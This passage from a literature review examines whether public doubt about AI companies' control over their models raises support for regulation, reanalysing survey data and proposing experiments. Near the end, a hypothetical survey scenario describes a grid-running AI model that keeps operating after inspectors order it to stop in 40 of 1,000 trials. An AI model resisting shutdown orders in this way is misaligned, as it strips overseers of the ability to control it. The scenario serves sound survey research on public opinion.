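| Dread | People who think AI could cause a catastrophe | Evidence that the worst harms are unlikely or reversible |
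| Trust in place of knowledge | People who doubt the companies and can't judge AI themselves | Reassurance about the companies, or better knowledge of AI |
| A bad regulator can be better than none | People who expect more harm from companies than from a flawed regulator | Evidence that companies are safe, or that the regulator stops nothing |
| Compensatory control | People who feel powerless but think the government means well | More say over AI in their own lives |

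Giving people the right to refuse AI decisions by their bank or employer would be a good test of compensatory control. It should reduce that group's demand for regulation but do little to reassure someone who fears a rogue model, because one person's refusal doesn't make the model safer.

Telling people about the regulator could help distinguish between other explanations. Suppose a researcher tells half of a sample that the officials who would oversee AI are corrupt. In Aghion and colleagues' model, support for regulation should fall, but people who expect enough harm from the companies should still favor it. Compensatory control predicts that feeling powerless will no longer make people more supportive, because the government no longer seems well-meaning. Dread makes no clear prediction, because none of the rating scales covered the quality of the regulator.

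A researcher could also vary how much harm a model can do. If a company loses control of a model that writes birthday cards, people have little to dread, and the likely damage is too small to justify a costly regulator. If demand for regulation still rose, people might be treating the incident as a sign of what the company's more powerful models could do. Or they might object on principle to a company selling a product it can't control, which would be a direct effect of distrust.

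### Could people see regulation as futile?

All of these explanations assume that people think the government can prevent at least some of the harm. But someone convinced that AI is uncontrollable might conclude that the government can't control it either, since a safety inspector has no special power over a model that its own engineers don't understand. In the numerical example, this person would expect the regulator to prevent none of the harm, so its cost would bring no benefit. Believing that AI is uncontrollable could therefore reduce demand for regulation.

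The psychometric research gives some reason to doubt that people usually see regulation as futile when they think a hazard is hard to reduce. Such hazards sat at the high end of the dread factor, where people also most wanted strict regulation. A sense of futility should have weakened that demand. However, hazards at that end also seemed fatal and catastrophic, which may have increased demand enough to hide any fatalism. Many of them were also physical facilities that a government could close, such as nuclear reactors, whereas people can copy a published AI model without limit.

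Even if a government can't make an AI model safe, it may be able to stop a company from building or releasing it. People who think control is impossible might therefore lose interest in disclosure and testing, which assume that somebody can fix the problems they reveal, and support a ban instead.

Whether people who doubt developers' control over their models want regulation should depend on whether they think governments can restrain the companies. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 52% said governments have the power to regulate AI's development, about twice the share who trusted developers to control their models. Doubters who believe governments have that power have a reason to want a ban, while those who think a banned company would move abroad, or that China would build the same model anyway, have less reason to want any rule. If a survey combined these two groups, their answers could cancel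 out, and doubt about developers' control would seem to have no effect on demand for regulation even if it strongly influenced both groups.

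## Do people who doubt AI companies want more regulation?

In a 2023 survey of Americans, people who distrusted the AI industry were more likely to want AI development slowed down. In a survey of seven countries at the end of 2025, distrust of technology companies made almost no difference to whether people thought AI needed regulation. Both results could be right, because the surveys measured different kinds of trust and support for very different amounts of regulation. Neither survey shows whether doubt about developers' control over their models is linked to demand for regulation independently of general distrust of the companies.

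### Trust and support for a slowdown in the United States

Bullock and colleagues used the 2023 AIMS supplement to test whether trust and perceived risk predict support for strict AI policies. They combined people's answers into six scores, each from 1 to 7.

| Score | What the questions covered | Average | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry trust | Trust in companies; whether developers put safety over profits; whether they can control all versions of their AI | 3.34 | 1.83 |
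| Government trust | Trust in governments; whether they have the power to regulate AI; whether they can enforce the rules effectively | 4.24 | 1.56 |
| Trust in AI | Trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI | 3.91 | 1.62 |
| Perceived risk | Harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations; human extinction | 4.56 | 1.62 |
| Support for a slowdown | Public campaigns to slow AI down; support for, and opposition to, regulation that slows it down | 4.79 | 1.56 |
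| Support for bans | Bans on smarter-than-human AI, on data centres big enough to train it, and on sentient AI | 4.71 | 1.63 |

They then ran regressions in three steps. The first step included only personal characteristics, such as age, sex, income, politics and how often people came across AI. These explained 8% of the variation in support for a slowdown and 6% of the variation in support for bans. The second step added the three trust scores, and the third added perceived risk. This table shows how much support changed, in SDs, with each extra SD of trust or perceived risk:

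| | Slowdown, step 2 | Slowdown, step 3 | Bans, step 2 | Bans, step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry trust | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Government trust | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk | not included | 0.49 | not included | 0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

People who trusted the industry less supported a slowdown more strongly, even compared with people who perceived the same risk. They also supported bans somewhat more strongly, but not when compared with people who perceived the same risk. Perceived risk was the best predictor of support for both policies.

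The figure of −0.27 is easier to picture in points. Compare two people who give the same answers to everything except the question about developers' control, to which one says "yes" and the other "no". These answers score 7 and 1, so the doubter's industry trust, an average of three answers, is 2 points lower. The regression predicts that her support for a slowdown will be higher by:

(2 ÷ 1.83) × 0.27 × 1.56 ≈ 0.46 points

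That is nearly half a point on a seven-point scale. If the two people also perceive the same level of risk, the predicted difference falls to 0.24 points.

This calculation treats the three industry-trust questions as interchangeable, but nobody has tested whether they are. The whole link could come from the question about safety and profits, in which case doubting developers' control would make no difference. The question about control could also matter more than the other two, which an average wouldn't show.

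The link between industry trust and support for bans is also fragile. When Bullock and colleagues replaced the government-trust score with the single question about trusting governments, industry trust no longer significantly predicted support for bans (−0.07), even before they added perceived risk. Its link with support for a slowdown was more robust, at −0.21.

The subject of the bans may explain some of this. All three concerned sentient or smarter-than-human AI, and someone could object to creating a sentient machine however much they trusted the company doing it. Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, may also play a part. All three ban statements favoured a ban and all four risk statements said that AI was dangerous, so this bias would make the link between perceived risk and support for bans look stronger than it is. It would affect the slowdown score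 less, because one of that score's three statements opposed regulation.

### Why trust in government seems to work in both directions

In the survey as a whole, people with more trust in government did not favour regulation more, contrary to what Bullock and colleagues conclude. The correlation between the government-trust score and support for a slowdown was −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. For the single question about trusting governments, it was −0.28, so people who trusted governments more were less supportive of a slowdown.

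The regression gives a positive figure for trust in government because it compares people with the same trust in the industry. People who trust the government tend to trust AI companies too (the correlation is 0.50), and people who trust AI companies are less supportive of a slowdown (−0.41). In the population as a whole, this indirect negative link roughly cancels out the positive link between trust in government and support for a slowdown.

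With only these two kinds of trust in a regression, the coefficient for government trust follows directly from the three correlations. The top line subtracts the part of government trust's correlation that comes through industry trust, and the bottom line adjusts for the overlap between the two:

(−0.05 − (−0.41 × 0.50)) ÷ (1 − 0.50²) = 0.155 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.21

This is close to the 0.23 in the second step of the full regression. Statisticians call this pattern *suppression*.

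The conclusion about trust in government therefore holds only among people with similar opinions of the companies and of AI. If trust rose in every institution at once, including AI companies, support for a slowdown might not change.

Much of the positive coefficient for trust in government also seems to come from belief that governments are able to regulate AI, rather than from trust in them. Two of the three questions in the government-trust score asked about this ability. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the coefficient fell from 0.23 to 0.09. This fits the idea that people want rules only if they expect them to work, though those who already want rules may persuade themselves that the government could enforce them.

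### How large is the link with industry trust?

The answer depends on which other opinions the regression holds constant. The formula for two kinds of trust can also be used for industry trust:

(−0.41 − (−0.05 × 0.50)) ÷ (1 − 0.50²) ≈ −0.51

With only government trust held constant, and leaving aside personal characteristics, each additional standard deviation of trust in industry went with about half a standard deviation less support for a slowdown. Also controlling for trust in AI roughly halved this to −0.27, and adding perceived risk halved it again to −0.14.

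Which of these estimates is nearest the truth depends on why people who doubt AI companies also distrust chatbots and think AI is dangerous. If they do so because they doubt that companies can control AI, then distrust of chatbots and perceived risk are steps by which that doubt leads to demand for regulation. Holding them constant removes part of the effect that the regression is meant to measure, and −0.51 would be nearer the truth. But if some people are simply uneasy about new technology, and this makes them distrust chatbots, fear AI and suspect the companies, then the regression should hold that unease constant. Trust in AI and perceived risk are the best available stand-ins for it, and in that case even −0.14 might overstate the effect.

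The published figures do show how much of the link passes through perceived risk, if risk is a step on the way. Between the second and third steps, the coefficient for slowdowns changed by 0.13 (from −0.27 to −0.14), and the coefficient for bans changed by 0.16 (from −0.11 to 0.05). Dividing each change by the coefficient for perceived risk gives the link between industry trust and perceived risk:

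0.13 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.27 and 0.16 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 0.27

People with one SD more trust in the industry therefore perceived about 0.27 SD less risk. This link is stronger than the 0.16 that Pauer and colleagues found for trust in authorities across 33 hazards, so perceived risk could explain more of the link between trust and demand for regulation in the case of AI companies than that study suggests. On this reading, perceived risk accounts for about half of the link between trust and support for slowdowns, and all of the link between trust and support for bans.

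The perceived-risk questions may also overlap with the belief under study. They covered whether AI would cause harm or extinction but not how, and some people who expected extinction presumably did so because they thought developers would lose control. For these people, holding perceived risk constant nearly holds doubt about control constant too.

Because the survey took place only once, it can't show which of these accounts is correct. Bullock and colleagues also tested their hypotheses on existing data without registering them in advance, and they call for experiments to establish causation. The Sentience Institute's report on the same survey describes a cluster of risk-related attitudes. One would expect this pattern if a single underlying attitude to AI produced many of the answers, or if one attitude led to another.

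### The seven-country survey

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. People in every country tended to agree that "AI requires regulation". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the overall average was 5.28, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

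Trust in technology companies barely predicted these answers. After allowing for country, age, education, perceived risk and several other factors, people with high confidence in technology companies scored 0.13 points higher than people with low confidence. The 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.29, so there may be no difference. If there is one, it goes in the opposite direction from the American finding, with people who trust the companies slightly more likely to think AI needs regulation.

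Lundgren and Tallberg correctly describe this result as not significant in their text, but their table marks it with an asterisk, which the key defines as significant at the 5% level. The estimate is only 1.66 times its standard error, and significance at that level requires about 1.96 times. The asterisks throughout the table fit looser thresholds than the key gives. A second analysis looked only at whether people agreed that AI requires regulation, ignoring how strongly. In that analysis, people with high confidence in technology companies had about 30% higher odds of agreeing, a significant difference. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned either analysis in advance and describe both as exploratory.

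Their main study was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

- whether they would strengthen people's safety against AI harms or strengthen technological innovation
- whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules
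- whether the rules would be national or international

The features were combined at random, so any difference in how often people chose proposals with a particular feature must come from that feature. People chose proposals that promoted safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals that promoted innovation. The other two features mattered much less, with people favouring government authorities and international rules by about 3 points each.

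The 12-point figure understates the preference for safety. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. Spread over the remaining 57%, the gap is about 22 points, meaning people chose safety over innovation roughly 61% to 39% when they had to pick one.

The preference also varied widely between countries. It was 22 points in the United Kingdom, 21 in Germany, 17 in the United States, 14 in South Africa and 9 in Brazil. In India (3 points) and China (1 point) it was too small to distinguish from zero.

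People who found AI's consequences for society unpredictable had a stronger preference for safety, as Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted before the survey. So did people who saw AI as a risk and people who expected it to affect them badly. The question about unpredictability is only a loose measure of doubt about developers' control, though it is the closest one in the survey. A model that its developer fully controls can still have unpredictable effects on society, and someone who is sure that developers will lose control of AI could find its consequences predictable.

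This finding is also a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment, because the researchers randomised the features of the proposals but not people's beliefs. People who find AI unpredictable may differ from people who don't in other ways that could explain their preference for safety.

Trust in technology companies did matter for one of the conjoint choices, which was who should develop the rules. People with more confidence in the companies had a weaker preference for government rules over company rules, though even they slightly preferred the government's. So trust may affect who people want to write the rules more than whether they want rules at all.

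### How both results could be right

In the American survey, the correlation between industry trust and support for a slowdown was −0.41. In the seven-country survey, the correlation between trust in technology companies and agreement that AI requires regulation was 0.04. The gap is much too large to be due to chance. Differences in control variables don't explain it either, because neither correlation adjusts for any.

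The surveys' results most likely differ because they measured different kinds of demand for regulation. The statement "AI requires regulation" is mild enough that someone who trusts Google can agree with it, thinking of privacy rules or labels on fake videos, and still object to a government that deliberately slows down Google's research. Distrust might therefore have little effect on whether people want any rules but a large effect on whether they want strict ones.

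Other results from the seven-country survey support this. Perceived risk, the best predictor of support for a slowdown in the American survey, had a correlation of only 0.11 with agreement that AI requires regulation, compared with 0.60 in the American data. People who found AI unpredictable were, if anything, slightly less likely to agree that it requires regulation (−0.07), but they had a stronger preference for safety in the conjoint experiment. The same people gave both answers, so differences in country or year can't explain the contrast.

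Agreement with the general statement may partly reflect familiarity with the topic. Highly educated people scored 0.66 points higher than people with little education, about the same as the difference between people who saw AI as a risk and people who saw it as an opportunity (0.63). People who saw AI as neither were the least likely to agree. Some of them probably had no firm opinion and chose the middle answer to both questions. About 39% of respondents also failed a test of whether they were reading carefully, and careless answers weaken most correlations. But the test was demanding, and the conjoint results hardly changed when Lundgren and Tallberg excluded these people.

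The trust questions differed too. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in "technology companies", which include firms that make phones or run online shops. The three AIMS questions were all about AI, and two concerned its creators' priorities and their control over it. Someone happy with her phone could be very confident in technology companies and still doubt that OpenAI can control its models.

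The link between distrust and demand for regulation may also vary by country. The seven-country regression estimates only the average link, which could be near zero if distrust goes with more demand in the United States and less elsewhere. A person who distrusts both companies and the state might see little point in regulation, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in the two often goes together (a correlation of 0.44). Estimating the link separately for the 2,012 American respondents would show whether country explains the conflict.

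Finally, opinion may have changed in the two and a half years between the surveys. By late 2025, regulation may have seemed so reasonable that even people who trusted the companies supported it. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because a German survey from before ChatGPT's release also did not find a link between distrust and demand for binding rules.

The simplest test would be to ask the same people both trust questions and both kinds of regulation question. If the kind of regulation is what matters, both measures of trust should predict support for a slowdown, and neither should predict agreement that AI requires regulation.

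### German surveys

*Sustainability challenges of artificial intelligence and Citizens' regulatory preferences* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2023) surveyed 1,025 Germans about AI assistants. Respondents said how much they supported six kinds of government measure to make the assistants more transparent, and the same six to make them use less energy. A factor analysis grouped the measures into "soft" ones (information, labels and financial rewards for good practice) and "hard" ones (financial penalties, legal standards and bans).

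People with more trust in technology companies were more supportive of soft measures. But trust had no significant link with support for hard measures, and no consistent link with support for all six measures combined. König and colleagues had expected distrust to increase demand for hard measures. They conclude that companies can lose the public's trust without necessarily facing calls for stricter rules.

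The slowdown that Bullock and colleagues call "softer" is much stricter than anything in the German survey's soft group. Support for voluntary labels and rewards isn't demand for regulation in the sense of binding rules. In effect, the German survey found that people who distrust technology companies have less faith in voluntary measures but are no keener on compulsory ones. This makes some sense, because a label is useless if the company lies on it, so distrust is a good reason to reject labels. To want a ban, people must also believe that the product could do enough damage to justify one.

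That belief was probably rare because the survey described assistants that help with everyday tasks and asked about their transparency and electricity use. A survey about models that could help build weapons might have found a stronger link between distrust and demand for hard measures.

Some other results differ from the American ones. Trust in government and parliament wasn't linked to support for either kind of measure. People who thought the political parties were competent to regulate AI were more supportive of soft measures but not of hard ones. The strongest predictor of support for both kinds was concern for future generations. AIMS measured this concern only as a fear that AI would harm future generations. König and colleagues also found that people's desire for control over their own lives didn't predict support for hard measures. This is only weak evidence against compensatory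 control theory, because the theory is about people who feel they lack control rather than people who like having it.

A German government survey from June 2023 came closer to the subject of control. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed its telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over. About 40% strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, and another 30% somewhat agreed. Interviewers also asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI and whether the European Union's planned AI rules were too strict, appropriate or not strict enough.

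Fear of uncontrollable AI had almost no connection with the first answer, because 90% of people wanted legal requirements whatever they feared. It had a much clearer connection with the second. Cremaschi and colleagues used a *Bayesian network*, a model that estimates how the probability of one answer changes with the others. It produced these estimates:

| "I fear AI will become uncontrollable" | Think EU rules are not strict enough | Think EU rules are appropriate |
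|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 48% | 35% |
| Somewhat agree | 28% | 54% |
| Somewhat disagree | 14% | 64% |
| Strongly disagree | 17% | 55% |

This is good evidence that the choice of question matters. If the survey had asked only about legal requirements, fear of losing control would have seemed irrelevant to people's views on regulation. The same may be true of trust in the seven-country survey.

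Cremaschi and colleagues report that fear of uncontrollable AI accounts for 87.7% of the variance in opinions of the EU rules. This figure seems to describe how much their statistical model's predictions change when the answer about fear changes. It can't refer to the variance in individual people's answers, because the probabilities in the table imply that fear accounts for only about 9% of the variance in whether someone thinks the rules are not strict enough.

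This fear is about AI in general, so it is closer to doubt about humanity's control of AI than about a company's control of its own models. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the EU rules, so most were judging the strictness of rules that were new to them. Some may have called the rules too weak out of fear, without knowing what they required. The analysis included no question about trust in companies, so it can't show whether fearful people blamed the developers.

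### Evidence from other countries

For *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo surveyed people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and August 2024. As they expected, support for regulation was affected by arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulation and whether anyone other than the government could regulate AI. All three kinds of argument had an effect in most of the countries, across areas including privacy, misinformation and job losses. Mentioning the costs of regulation reduced support the most.

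The argument about alternatives is the most relevant to trust in companies. If people are less keen on regulation when they hear that someone else could deal with the problem, doubting that companies can police themselves should make them keener. But self-regulation requires both the ability and the will to control a model, so this still doesn't separate doubts about competence from doubts about motives. The effect of drawbacks also suggests why trust might matter more for a slowdown than for regulation in general, since a slowdown has an obvious drawback and people who trust the companies have less reason to accept it.

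### An analysis that would isolate developer control

Researchers could examine doubt about developers' control without a new survey, because Pauketat and colleagues have published the AIMS data. The analysis would differ from the one by Bullock and colleagues in five ways:

1. Enter the three industry-trust questions separately instead of averaging them. This would compare people who disagree about developers' control but have the same general trust in companies and the same opinion of their motives.
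2. Treat "yes", "not sure" and "no" as three groups, instead of assuming that "not sure" lies exactly half way between the other two.
3. Report the results before and after adding trust in AI and perceived risk, since either could be a step between doubt and demand for regulation.
4. Analyse each policy statement separately, which would leave out the one about public campaigns and show whether the three bans have different supporters.
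5. Test whether doubt about developers' control matters more among people who think governments have the power to regulate AI.

If people who answered "no" on control were more supportive of a slowdown than people who answered "yes", even among those who gave the same answer about safety and profits, this would be the first direct evidence that doubt about control is linked to demand for regulation independently of distrust of motives. If the difference disappeared in that comparison, distrust of motives would be the better explanation. Even then, distrust of motives might lead people to doubt companies' control, and that doubt might lead them to want regulation.

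If people who answered "not sure" supported a slowdown as much as those who answered "no", companies would need to convince the public that they can control their models, not just avoid visible failures.

The survey is large enough to detect a moderate difference. On the corrected figures, about 296 people said "yes" and 504 said "no". A simple comparison of their average support for a slowdown would have a margin of error of about 0.22 points on the seven-point scale. Holding the other two industry-trust questions constant would widen this to nearly 0.3 points, because answers to the three questions are closely correlated. The 0.46-point difference the original regression predicts would be clearly detectable, but the 0.24-point difference it predicts with perceived risk held constant might not be.

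Researchers should publish their analysis plan before opening the data. There are several policy statements and many possible combinations of controls, so someone who tried them all would probably find a statistically significant result by chance.

The fifth test, on the government's power, is the most likely to fail for lack of data. It would compare four groups, and the smallest, people who trust developers' control over their models but think governments can't regulate AI, might contain only about 70 people. The analysis could detect an effect only if the gap between doubters and non-doubters differed by more than half a point between people who believe in the government's power and people who don't. To detect a difference of a quarter of a point between those gaps, a new survey would need about five times as many respondents.

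## Does changing what people believe about control change what they want?

No published experiment appears to have changed people's belief that AI companies can control their models and then measured whether they wanted more regulation. Related experiments have tested people's responses to frightening articles about AI, government departments that hand decisions over to it, and an AI project with no safeguards. The articles raised support for regulation but also made people more pessimistic about AI in general, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from doubt about developers' control.

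### What random assignment can and can't show

Surveys like those by Bullock and colleagues and Lundgren and Tallberg can't establish cause. Asking the same people before and after they hear an argument also has problems. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered questions before and after a book talk on whether AI could destroy humanity. People who go to such a talk may be unusually open to its argument, and some may change their answers because they can guess what the organisers hope to hear.

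Random assignment makes people who read a message similar, on average, to people who don't, but a story about an AI agent that ignores its developer may also frighten readers or make the company seem careless. To isolate the effect of the belief about control, a researcher would need a second story that was just as frightening but in which the developer stayed in control.

### Articles about AI's dangers

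In a May 2024 experiment, about 3,000 Americans read one of three randomly assigned texts: a mock news article on AI's dangers, including serious errors, surveillance and harm from unfeeling robots; an article on its benefits; or a one-sentence definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the article on dangers worsened people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points but raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21. The article on benefits had no clear effect on views of regulation.

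The researchers in this experiment removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply that rule to the comparison group, which was given no article. The remaining readers may therefore have been more careful, or more interested in AI, than the comparison group.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested messages about AI's energy use on 2,142 Americans. Some people read that AI consumes as much energy as whole countries, others read that it makes buildings more efficient, and a comparison group read neither. The message about energy consumption lowered people's opinion of AI's environmental impact by 29.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100. It raised support for regulating AI companies by 5.4 points on a scale of the same length.

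That rise is only just distinguishable from chance. Brodeur and colleagues predicted its direction in advance and used a one-sided test, which ignores differences in the other direction. If the message had no effect, a rise at least this large would occur 2.7% of the time. The more common two-sided test would double this to 5.4%, slightly above the usual 5% limit. They write in their abstract that the positive message lowered support for regulation, but the 4.2-point fall was not significant even by the one-sided test.

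In both experiments, support for regulation moved much less than beliefs about AI's effects did:

0.21 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.26 and 5.4 ÷ 29.4 ≈ 0.18

If beliefs about control worked the same way, a message would have to change them a lot to noticeably affect demand for regulation. One reason may be that most people already want regulation. Brodeur and colleagues' comparison group averaged 42 on the −100 to 100 scale, so many people had little room to become more supportive. A question about a slowdown or a ban would leave more room.

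Neither experiment was about developers' control. A data centre that uses a lot of electricity is working as its owner intended. The message about energy, an article about electricity bills, also lowered people's expectations of AI's impact on humanity by 10.5 points, so a story about a rogue model would almost certainly affect more than opinions of its developer.

Information about jobs has a weaker effect on average. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) gave people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work. Support for regulation rose modestly overall, but the news strongly affected support among people who knew more about technology. Evidence about developers' control might also have the most effect on people who can follow it. That would be some evidence against the theory that trust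 in a company matters most to people who can't judge its technology themselves.

Very short messages may have almost no effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment with 1,936 Americans. It tested a "Pandora's box" frame, which presents a technology as potentially out of control, using one sentence that said AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". The sentence did not significantly change support for AI compared with no message, but support was 0.17 SD lower than among people who read a sentence about AI's benefits. The experiment took place before ChatGPT, and the warning did not mention developers or control.

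### Messages about losing control

An unpublished experiment with 1,200 Americans came closer to testing this. Three groups read articles saying that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misused it or because it got out of control. One article was purely frightening, one described promising ways to reduce the danger, and one combined the two. All three increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them. The purely frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in development the most.

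People who thought regulation would be effective were more likely to support it, and the hopeful article seemed to work partly by encouraging this belief. This fits the idea that people who see AI as uncontrollable may also see rules as futile unless persuaded otherwise. But every article combined misuse with loss of control, so the experiment can't show whether doubts about control had a separate effect.

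*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent experiment to measure beliefs about control. The study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found that it makes little difference. In a separate test, 97 people answered questions before and after reading articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The questions on control, such as whether humans might become unable to turn off advanced AI, were more about humanity's control over AI than a company's control over its models.

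Hou and colleagues used *Bayes factors*, which compare how well the data fit a real change in opinion with how well they fit no change. The result was inconclusive for beliefs about losing control. People did become less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. The data on testing were about 37 times more likely if opinion had changed than if it hadn't.

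The testing result is weaker than it looks. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If the second set was harder to answer positively, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The people who read the other articles answered the same questions, and the data are public, so anyone could solve this problem by comparing the groups.

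The articles did not seem to change how much responsibility people assigned to developers when AI caused harm. People can therefore become more worried about AI without blaming the companies more. The experiment included no questions about regulation.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, more successfully changed people's sense of control. They showed each of 1,198 people in the United Kingdom three scenarios, about taxes, welfare benefits and bail. In some scenarios officials did the work, and in others AI did routine tasks and brought benefits such as efficiency. Some of the AI scenarios added a drawback: the government could no longer manage without the AI, people could not properly challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

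People then rated how much they agreed that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and that anonymous forces make decisions affecting their lives. On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 4.14 when officials did the work and about 4.50 when AI did it well. Among people whose scenario included a drawback, average agreement was between 5.36 and 5.43, and between 66% and 71% wanted the state to use less AI.

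The scenarios without drawbacks raised trust in government by half a point while making people feel less in control, so trust and a sense of control can move in opposite directions. People might likewise come to trust a company more because its products are useful, while becoming less sure that anyone controls those products.

These results are weak evidence about demand for regulation, though. In these scenarios, citizens and officials lost control, and wanting the state to use less AI is different from wanting rules for the companies that make it. The drawbacks also reduced trust in government. When a private company loses control of a model, people can turn to the government for help, but here the government had caused the problem.

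### A company with no safeguards

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, ran the closest experiment on a company's conduct. In May 2024, they asked Americans and AI researchers to imagine working for a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model could perceive and feel. One group learned nothing more. A second learned that the company had no safeguards to make it less likely that the model would suffer, and a third learned that it did have them. These are the answers from the American public:

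| What people learned | Support the project | Oppose it | Average (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 42% | 34% | 0.04 |
| No safeguards | 21% | 60% | −0.70 |
| Safeguards in place | 48% | 30% | 0.25 |

The lack of safeguards reduced support by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale, a much larger effect than the articles about AI's dangers had. Having safeguards raised support by only 0.21 points, which could easily be due to chance. AI researchers reacted in much the same way.

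Perhaps people assume that any sensible company has safeguards, so hearing about them adds little. Mentioning safeguards against suffering may also make people think about suffering, and the worry cancels out the reassurance. Either way, bad news about an AI company may increase demand for regulation more than good news reduces it.

It is hard to say how far this applies to developers' control. The safeguards protected the model from suffering, not people from the model, and a company could have complete control over a model that suffers. A missing safeguard also looks like a sign of bad motives, since the scenario never suggested that the company had tried and failed to create one. Finally, someone who opposes a project may want the company to drop it without wanting a law against it.

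### Would assurances from companies work?

Companies often respond to doubts by publishing their own safety tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of AI companies, cites research from several industries finding that audits made an organisation's claims more credible than self-reporting alone. People interviewed about AI labels for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) also preferred labels from an unbiased third party, and some doubted that companies should certify themselves.

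But independent proof doesn't always reassure people. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, reviews mixed evidence on certificates. Seals of approval raised trust in shopping websites, but some studies of other labels, including labels for AI, found no effect. People may not have known what the labels meant. A certificate that a model passed a "shutdown test" could have the same problem.

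Brodeur and colleagues found that it made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered their message. But neither messenger had anything to gain, while a company has an obvious reason to exaggerate its control over its models. The finding therefore doesn't show that a company's assurance would be as persuasive as an inspector's.

Even convincing proof that companies control their models might not reduce demand for regulation. Someone who learns that outside inspectors tested a model and found it safe may conclude that inspections work and that the law should require them.

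### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would vary a company's ability and its motives separately. Everyone would read about the same fictional company, whose AI model helps to run an electricity grid and has not yet harmed anyone. Two details would vary at random:

- **Ability:** Independent inspectors ordered the model to stop 1,000 times. It either stopped every time or carried on in 40 cases, and the company's engineers couldn't work out why.
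- **Motives:** The company had promised not to sell its customers' data. It either kept the promise at great expense or secretly broke it for profit.

The broken promise concerns data because a story about ignored safety warnings would also make people doubt the company's control. Crossing the two details produces four groups. The theories about why people want regulation suggest different results, though the researchers behind them did not make these predictions themselves:

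| Theory | Able, good motives | Able, bad motives | Unable, good motives | Unable, bad motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | Low demand | Slightly higher | High | High |
| Trust in place of knowledge | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| A bad regulator can be better than none | Low | High, especially for fines | High for blocking releases | High for both |
| Compensatory control | Low | Low | High among people who feel powerless | High among people who feel powerless |

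Dread should depend mostly on a company's ability to control its model, because a model it can't stop could cause a national blackout, while a company selling data is unpleasant but not catastrophic. If people rely on trust because they can't judge the technology, either kind of failure should make the model seem riskier, and both together should make it seem riskiest.

People who weigh the harm from companies against the cost of a regulator should favour fining a company that sells data, but blocking the release of a model that its engineers can't fix. The experiment should therefore measure support for several kinds of rule.

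Compensatory control predicts nearly the same pattern as dread, so researchers would need to ask participants beforehand how much control they feel they have over their own lives. If believing that companies cannot control their models raised demand for regulation mainly among people who feel powerless and think the government means well, that would favour compensatory control. An increase mainly among people who expected a catastrophe would favour dread.

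The simplest result to look for is the average difference between the "unable" and "able" groups. If inability made no difference while bad motives did, doubt about developers' control would probably not be an important cause of demand for regulation. Researchers could also check whether the two doubts add up. Suppose average support for a rule is 4.0 when the company is able and well-meaning, 4.6 when it has either failing and 4.7 when it has both. Bad motives then add 0.6 points if the company is able, but only 0.1 if it is already unable:

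(4.7 − 4.6) − (4.6 − 4.0) = −0.5

A negative number like this would suggest that one good reason to distrust a company is enough. Zero would mean that the effects of the two doubts add up.

A model that ignores orders is frightening in itself, so the effect of fear needs a separate test. A fifth group could read that the company is able and well-meaning, but that a hostile army is building its own AI to attack electricity grids. If this text raised demand for regulation as much as the one about the disobedient model, fear alone could explain the effect. Adjusting for how frightened people say they are would be less reliable, since doubt about control may raise demand for regulation partly by frightening people.

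Researchers should also check that each detail changed the belief it was meant to change. Some readers may decide that a company selling a model it can't stop must be greedy, so the "unable" groups would also differ in how they see the company's motives. To compare assurances, researchers could tell half of the readers that the company ran the shutdown tests itself. People who have just read that the company broke a promise should trust its word least.

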